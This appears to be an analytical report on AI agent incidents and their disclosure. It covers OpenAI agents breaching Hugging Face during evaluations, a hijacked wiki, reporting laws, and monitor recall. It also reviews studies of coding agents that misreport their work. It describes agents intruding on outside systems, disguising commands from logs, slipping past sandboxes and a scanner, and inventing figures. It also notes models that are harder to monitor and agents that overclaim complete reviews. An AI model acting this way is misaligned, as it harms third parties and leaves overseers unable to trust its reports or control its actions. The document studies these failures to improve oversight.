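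The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator-level control. They rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time.

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new board. Between 10 and 13 July they used credentials that Hugging Face customers had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's software, to run code on 41 production server workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

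An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the answer. It concerned later activity, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

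OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging its own system after studying the attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI's new rule addresses this weakness more directly by requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

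METR published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

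Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the automated scorer to reject those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

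METR states the limits of its account, which covers mostly 7 to 13 July and excludes the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's remedies. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR therefore independently supports the story of the attack, but readers depend almost entirely on OpenAI for information about the signs that staff missed in May and June.

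The two reports also differ on the integrity of the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agent had disguised at least one command, always on a small scale. Both statements could be true, because a log can accurately store an agent's text even when that text misrepresents what the agent ran.

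### Who noticed first, and who heard when

A second case involving OpenAI's agents began earlier but surfaced later. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, to store results and pass each other answers. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that the four outside researchers who investigated counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that those researchers discovered the activity and that no monitoring had caught it. It also cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything.

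Anthropic's case covers three intrusions by its models during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reports for Reuters that the company disclosed them on 30 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth row of the table comes from OpenAI's September reports, as summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A group of agents had been told to use only local files, but one of them put the files on the public internet to share them with the others.

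| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 10–13 July, with warning signs from May | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI had seen earlier signs | 20 July, when OpenAI explained its role | 16 July (intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| German wiki (OpenAI's agents) | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers, according to The Next Web | Unclear | 4 September (researchers); 5 September (OpenAI) |
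| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April, according to the Anadolu Agency | Apparently Anthropic, in its review of past runs | Unclear | 30 July |
| Local files put online (OpenAI's agents) | April | OpenAI, which published the case | Unclear | 16 September |

The table lists only some of the year's incidents. It leaves out both OpenAI agents' access to Australia's Medicare portal and the reports that Google's agents breached three organisations, so readers can't use it to compare developers.

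The table shows that outsiders sometimes recognise an incident before the developer does, even when the developer's staff have already seen part of it, but it can't show that outsiders are better at detection. Outsiders could notice the first two cases because the agents left traces on other people's systems. An incident that stays within a developer's own systems appears in the table only if the developer finds and publishes it, and incidents that nobody has found are missing.

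The gaps between dates are more informative than the column on who noticed first. The wiki case became public 64 days after the last recorded activity, so logs under a 30-day retention rule would have been deleted by then unless someone had already decided to keep them.

### Duties to report

Whether a developer has to report an incident depends on the kind of system, the kind of harm and the place. The main rules are these:

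| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice for such models | Providers that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
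| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
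| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The limits of two and 15 days come from the code, which OpenAI has signed. Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55, but that Article sets no number of days. Article 73 will matter little until the Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

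The thresholds exclude many events that a safety researcher would want to know about. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Next Web points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki case, so the case has no obvious reporting deadline. The code's deadlines also run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with poor monitoring may never face one.

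SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers the agents that disguised their commands in ExploitGym. Any report would go to a state office and be exempt from public-records requests, so the public might not hear of it.

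Whether Article 55 covers unreleased models is also disputed. According to The Next Web, its duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The case for exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and whose agents also ran code on Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI had configured the model differently for the test.

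OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that the report had been received but declined to say when, so claims that OpenAI filed it on 8 September are wrong. It is also uncertain whether this was the first Article 55 report, as those claims say. The Next Web calls it the first only since August, when the Commission gained the power to fine such providers, and adds that nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. Foo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission about their earlier incidents before making them public, but those briefings were not necessarily formal reports.

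The Commission has since used its new powers. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office was in contact with the company about it. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, described the AI Office's formal requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

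### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports. The framework is voluntary and covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It includes events without measurable harm, most of which don't meet the EU's thresholds.

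Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that involve outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI told The Korea Times and other outlets that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this last track (*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The incidents that matter most to other companies therefore have no publication deadline, though victims could be told privately much sooner.

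ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises the first six reports, which are informative about individual failures. An unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it used to continue its work; OpenAI found 27 instances of this. GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries during training to cover up mistakes. Another model used, without permission, an access key it had found online. When it couldn't get the figures it wanted, it invented them. The remaining cases involved a file that a model uploaded so that it could cite it as a source, another improvised message board, and local files that an agent put online.

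OpenAI warns that the six cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. They are also little evidence of how quickly the framework works, because the company collected them before it set the targets. The Indian Express dates the uploaded citation to October 2025, which would place it 11 months before publication and outside the six months that the reports were supposed to cover.

OpenAI still decides whether to publish. It says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until it does, readers can't tell whether a month without reports had no incidents or had incidents that staff judged didn't need publishing.

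### Under-reporting and rising counts

An incident goes unreported if nobody notices it, if the person who notices it doesn't recognise it as an incident, or if someone decides to keep it quiet. Failure to recognise incidents gets less attention than concealment, but events at OpenAI suggest that it matters. In late May, staff saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission, but that information did not reach the people who handled the July response.

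Better detection and reporting therefore raise the count. If 200 incidents occur in a year and 20% are reported, the published total is 40. If 150 occur the next year and 60% are reported, the total is 90. The published total more than doubles, although the true number fell by a quarter. Better detection and reporting probably explain part of the surge in disclosures after July 2026, because the Hugging Face attack gave other developers a reason to search their old logs. But agents also became more capable and did more work in that period, so better searching can't explain the whole surge.

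Dates help to separate the two explanations. If most newly reported incidents happened long before they were discovered, the developer has been searching its archive. If they are recent and the monitors have not changed, the agents are more likely to be behaving worse or doing more. An operator should therefore publish the date of each event, the date of its discovery, and any change in monitoring coverage. A company that reports no near misses deserves more suspicion than one that reports many, because it would be strange for any complicated system to have incidents but no near misses.

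### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for lesser events since 1976, on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to describe near misses, including those they caused.

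NASA has no power to punish the people who send it safety reports, and it removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database. The FAA does not use the reports to discipline the people who wrote them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets some further conditions. This gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that no inspector would have found. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur, because people choose whether to send them.

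Each system would cover a different gap in agent reporting. Mandatory reports suit events that reach an outsider's systems, since the victim needs to know which credentials to cancel and cannot wait for someone to volunteer the information. Confidential reports suit near misses and the doubts of junior staff. Like the aviation system, OpenAI's channel for employees lets anyone raise a concern, but the concern goes to the reporter's employer rather than to an independent body such as NASA.

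Copying the aviation system would also be difficult. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing names from a report protects its author. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual internal server might identify the company immediately. The protection should cover the engineer who reports an incident, not the company. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for a serious breach by being the first to report it.

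Fear of punishment affects outside investigators too. METR acknowledges that while editing its report, it knew criticism might discourage developers from inviting researchers in again, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have faced the same dilemma.

### The crash report that Cruise left incomplete

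A legal duty to report does not guarantee a complete report. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required companies to report such crashes within a day and to update the report ten days later. Cruise filed the required reports, but the first two described the collision and left out the dragging, the only fact that pointed to a serious fault in the Cruise car's software. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October.

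The full video from the car showed what had happened, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal agency $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

A regulator who had received only the written report would have thought the driverless car was just unlucky. The form let the company choose where its account of the incident ended. Reporting rules for agents could reduce this risk by requiring companies to submit a timeline that runs until someone has stopped the agent and checked every system it touched, along with the underlying records. For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, those records would include the victim's own, which the developer can't select or edit.

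## Recording changes in an agent's capabilities

Every piece of safety evidence, including an incident report, has to identify the exact version of the agent, because a figure describes only the version it was measured on. At 50% recall, as before, 10,000 clean runs put the upper bound on the refund agent's anomaly rate at 0.06%. But if the shop replaced the model after the first 9,000 runs, the new model has completed only 1,000, and the upper bound for the agent now in use is 0.6%. The shop could count the earlier runs only if the two models behave alike, which it still needs to find out.

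Two scores published under the same product name can describe different versions of the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's new flagship model, Astra, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It notes that the figures for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch.

### What can change

Replacing the model is the most obvious change, but several others can affect what an agent can do. One is a change to a tool's schema, the description of the inputs the tool accepts.

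| What changes | Example at the shop | Effect on earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The shop moves to a newer model | Every rate measured on the old model needs checking |
| System prompt | The shop adds "settle complaints quickly" | The agent may pay doubtful claims that it used to hand to staff |
| Tools and schemas | The refund tool starts to accept any card number | Refunds to strangers' cards become possible |
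| Permissions | The ceiling rises from £100 to £200 | Each mistake can cost more, and fewer refunds need a grant |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes between conversations | One false note can affect many later runs |
| Permitted running time | The limit rises from ten minutes to a whole night | The agent can make many more attempts after a refusal |
| Number of cooperating agents | Twenty agents share one queue | Runs are no longer independent of each other |

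Developers also build new products on existing models. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. A safety figure from short coding sessions with Astra might not apply to agents that run continuously.

A new monitor, sampling rate or severity scale can also suddenly change a published rate even when the agent stays the same. OpenAI, for instance, now tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour, up from 6, and advises readers not to compare scores across its system cards. Some safeguards affect both the agent and the evidence. A monitor that can pause a run, for example, changes both what the agent completes and what staff count.

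### A model that kept trying

An agent can start working for longer periods without a new tool or permission, so an operator can easily overlook the change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not shown.

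Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent's programs can reach. The new model often looked for a way around them. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

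A test that ended each run after 30 minutes would have recorded no breach, even with the same model, tools and permissions. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub, so their clean results did not show how the new model would behave.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way past the scanner and openly explained this to the user. OpenAI concludes that a control that checks actions one at a time can allow a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole.

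OpenAI paused the internal deployment. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and gave users a clearer view of the model's work. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

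The account describes the failures candidly but gives little evidence that the repair worked. It omits how many situations OpenAI replayed and how many sessions have run since. Replaying known failures also can't measure how well the monitor catches new ones. The clean record covers only the restored internal use. In the same month, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during evaluations that lacked this kind of monitoring.

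Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account. He objects that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do not remove its tendency to make them. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether he is right, because the company changed the model's training, the monitor and the users' controls together. If incidents became rarer after access resumed, any of these changes could be the reason.

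### When the model and monitor change together

Suppose the shop replaces its model and its monitor on the same day. The old monitor flagged 4 anomalies per 10,000 runs, and the new one flags 2. Staff check every flag and find no false alarms. The shop could announce that anomalies have halved.

If the old monitor caught 80% of real anomalies and flagged 4 per 10,000 runs, and the new one catches 40% and flags 2, the true rate was 5 per 10,000 both before the change (4 / 0.8) and after it (2 / 0.4). The agent is no safer, and the shop now misses three anomalies in every 10,000 runs, up from one.

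To tell the causes apart, the shop can run both models on the same tasks, then run both monitors on all the transcripts. The table shows the number of flags per 10,000 runs expected under each explanation.

| Combination | Only the monitor got worse | Only the model got better |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old monitor | 4 | 4 |
| Old model, new monitor | 2 | 4 |
| New model, old monitor | 4 | 2 |
| New model, new monitor | 2 | 2 |

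The shop's original figures fill only the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same numbers. The shop can distinguish the explanations by filling in the middle rows, where their predictions differ. Using the same tasks also rules out easier complaints after the change as an explanation. The shop would have to simulate the payments, because otherwise both agents would refund the same customer.

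This comparison takes many runs because anomalies are rare. The shop would need about 120,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4 flags per 10,000 runs from 2 at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring recall directly takes far less work. Of 50 planted violations, the old monitor should flag about 40 and the new one about 20, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If the shop can't run either test, it can at least replace the monitor and the model in different months.

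### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to monitor

A monitor's recall can fall even if the monitor stays the same, because a new model may leave less evidence for it to find. OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much this can matter.

Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI compared it with Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier part of each conversation and had each model produce the final turn, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. The same monitor graded both sets of results. At the two highest severity levels, it raised 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, or 53% fewer. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

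On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's monitorability (how well monitors can detect its misbehaviour) was lower than Sol's. According to the system card, Astra writes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production monitor does, generally did worse on Astra. Astra was also better at shaping its reasoning on request, following OpenAI's rules for writing it, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of cases of roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 16.1% for Sol.

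This makes the 53% fall harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misalignment in the simulation by judging the models' reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Readers can't rule this out without knowing the monitor's recall for each model.

Other results suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. In simulated office work, with the instructions users get by default, Astra caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 3.0% of tests, and Sol did so in 8.0%. Such outcomes should depend less on how much a model writes about its reasons. Both comparisons are weaker if the models recognised that they were being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. However,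 the fall in serious flags was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. An operator that adopts a new model should therefore measure its monitor's recall again, even if the monitor has not changed.

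### What a change record contains

A change record lets a reader work out which figures still apply to the agent. Here is one for the change to the shop's refund tool:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Refund tool, schema 4 to schema 5; the agent can now pay a card other than the one used for the purchase |
| Why | Customers whose cards had expired could not get refunds |
| When | 5 November, 09:00, for all refunds |
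| Who approved it | Head of payments |
| Earlier evidence that no longer holds | The count of zero refunds to strangers' cards; the monitor's recall for severe violations |
| What staff retested | 200 fraudulent requests to use another card, sent through the agent and the monitor |
| What staff did not retest | Conversations in languages other than English |

The row on earlier evidence takes the most judgement to fill in. Schema 4 made it impossible to pay a stranger's card, so the old count of zero doesn't show whether the agent would refuse such a request. If a change record listed only the new schema number, readers would have to work this out themselves.

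OpenAI's July account would be incomplete as a change record. It explains what the company changed and broadly what it retested, but gives no version numbers or exact dates for the pause or the return. Astra's system card has a dated public change log, which had six entries by the end of September. One entry reports that OpenAI corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test. This is good practice, but the log covers changes to the card, so an update to the deployed agent would appear there only if OpenAI also edited the card.

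Change records also make it possible to test the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". To do this, Zhao has to compare run records with the versions in force for the model, the tool schemas and every control that decides whether an action takes effect, such as the approval gate. One run on 6 November with schema 4 would contradict the claim. If a run had no schema identifier, Zhao could not tell whether the claim was true.

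Zhao's list omits the system prompt and the agent's memory. The shop could cover both by storing a hash of each at the start of every run. The harness usually writes all these identifiers, so a fault could make it log schema 5 while using schema 4. Where possible, the checker should compare the logged identifiers with records kept by the developer's servers and the payment service.

### What triggers a new disclosure

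Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Changes that result from a system continuing to learn after release are exempt if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. This encourages planning, but a provider could also describe future changes so broadly that few of them would require a new assessment.

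CERRE, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a modification can also move a system into a different risk category. If the shop let its agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, the agent might become high-risk without any change to the model. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

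California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the National Law Review describes as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a phrase the law does not define. The law counts a model as deployed when a third party can use it, so OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model would not have required a report. Large developers must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. None of these duties would apply to a shop that gave its agent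 a new tool.

Voluntary standards don't yet fill this gap. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology known as NIST AI 300-1, includes a template for documenting models. The template requires only enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described, and its field for updates and monitoring is optional. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters on its output. It leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. A shop could therefore complete the model template correctly without mentioning that its agent can now pay any card.

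The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected to this omission. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, and that researchers have already proposed several frameworks for documenting systems. Zhao suggested to NIST that the templates include a field for what decides whether an action the model produces takes effect. The draft lets organisations add their own fields, so an operator could already record this.

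A developer can also choose a measured ability as its trigger. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety framework. That level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Such a trigger can catch a dangerous change that involves no new tool or permission, but only if the tests reveal it.

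### Which changes to publish

A shop that edits its agent's prompt every week and its tools every month makes 64 changes a year, before counting updates to the model. Publishing a notice for each would make it hard to spot an important change, such as one that lets the agent send money to strangers' cards. Amironesei and Dunietz note that long documents can overwhelm readers and that more detail makes a document harder to keep current. Writing the notices would also take time that staff could spend on testing.

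A shop that deploys an agent has good reason not to publish every change to it, but still needs a complete internal log, since an investigator may later have to find the one prompt edit that caused an incident. The shop can publish only changes to the agent's reach, meaning the systems, people and money it can affect, or its authority, meaning what it may do without asking. A higher refund ceiling, access to a new database or permission to work overnight would then require a public notice, while a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt would stay in the internal log.

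OpenAI's long-running model shows a weakness in this rule. Its official authority had not grown, and its instructions allowed it to post only to Slack, but it had become better able to get past the limits around it. The threshold therefore has to include what tests show the agent can reach, as well as what its settings allow. A new model should always trigger a notice, because nobody knows its practical reach until someone has tested it. Changes to monitors affect neither reach nor authority, but any published rate they interrupt needs a note beside it.

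Small changes can also add up. If the shop raised its refund limit from £100 to £200 in ten steps of £10, each increase might look too minor to report. The shop should therefore compare each new version of the agent with the last one it fully tested and disclosed, rather than with the version it is replacing.

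## How far agents' reports of their own work can be trusted

When the refund agent tells a customer that £40 is on its way, the customer has only that message to rely on until the money arrives. Similarly, programmers who hand a task to a coding agent often act on its message about files changed and tests passed without opening the log. Nearly all the research on such messages concerns coding agents, because many of their sessions leave public logs that researchers can check the messages against.

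### Four ways a report can mislead

| Problem | Refund example | What it takes to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "I refunded £40", but the payment gateway has no such payment | A record that contradicts the statement |
| Unsupported statement | "The money will arrive by Friday", though nothing the agent looked up gives a date | A log complete enough to show that the agent had no basis for saying so |
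| Omission | The agent mentions the refund but not that it first paid a stranger's card | The log, and a judgement about what the reader needed to know |
| Deliberate deception | Any of these, produced in order to mislead | Evidence about why the model produced the words |

An unsupported statement can turn out to be true. For example, an agent may say without evidence that money will arrive by Friday, and the money may arrive by then. Researchers can find false statements, unsupported statements and omissions by studying session logs, but they can't identify deception that way.

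### Evidence from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives the best estimate of how often agents misreport their work. It uses 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose users agreed to share their logs, with one report taken from each session where possible. Of the 435 reports in scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Accounting only for sampling error, the range is about 33% to 42%.

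"Unfaithful" covers claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish, and the study doesn't give separate rates for the two. The researchers left a claim unresolved if the evidence was missing but still counted the report in the total, so the true share of unfaithful reports could be higher. They also warn that 37.24% describes their sample, not SWE-chat as a whole. They sampled one report per session, so a report from a long session with twenty reports was less likely to be selected.

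To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers separately collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the older version, which was still running. A reader who checked only whether the tests had passed, or whether the service was healthy, would have found nothing wrong. The 339 claims include only errors that somebody noticed, so subtler errors are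 probably under-represented.

The researchers found those claims by starting from an earlier, larger study. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a programmer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37.24%, which is a share of reports. It also excludes any false claim that the programmer accepted.

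Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints per user message fell. But Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant growth in that share when they analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately. Inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of complaints about command-line agents and 20.36% of complaints about code-editor agents, so the shift toward command-line sessions over the period may explain part of the rise.

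*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines what agents omit from their reports. It matches claims to logged actions in the 5,115 of SWE-chat's 5,851 sessions that have both a final report and a log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims.

Low coverage isn't a fault in itself, since readers don't need a summary that lists every file the agent opened. It isn't a useful warning sign either, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the programmer later changed or removed its code than in other sessions.

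An agent's report can resemble what it planned to do more than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each agent's stated plan, log and report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. In the 2,327 sessions that had all three, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Such a report is least informative when something unexpected happened. The measure is coarse, however, because a report with only four claims contains little to compare.

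They also tried to count false claims by having a language model judge whether the log supported each one. On a test set of 99 claims, the model agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time, and its errors usually favoured the agent, so they drew no conclusions from the count.

These three studies all use SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate datasets. SWE-chat contains logs that programmers chose to publish, and about 83% of its sessions come from one product, Claude Code. None of the figures describes refund agents or private company systems.

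### A test in which the log settles the matter

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting the tasks themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five file-review tasks. One is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, and another is a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The prompts ask the agent to explain what its review covered and contain no pressure to lie. Each model can process all the files for a task at once.

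A program then checked the agent's tool calls. It counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent or one of its sub-agents, which is a very lenient standard. If any file remained untouched, a language model classified the agent's final report as claiming a complete review, not mentioning the gap, or admitting it. This method can identify a false claim without determining why the agent made it.

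Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The table shows what the agents reported in those runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
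| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
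| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

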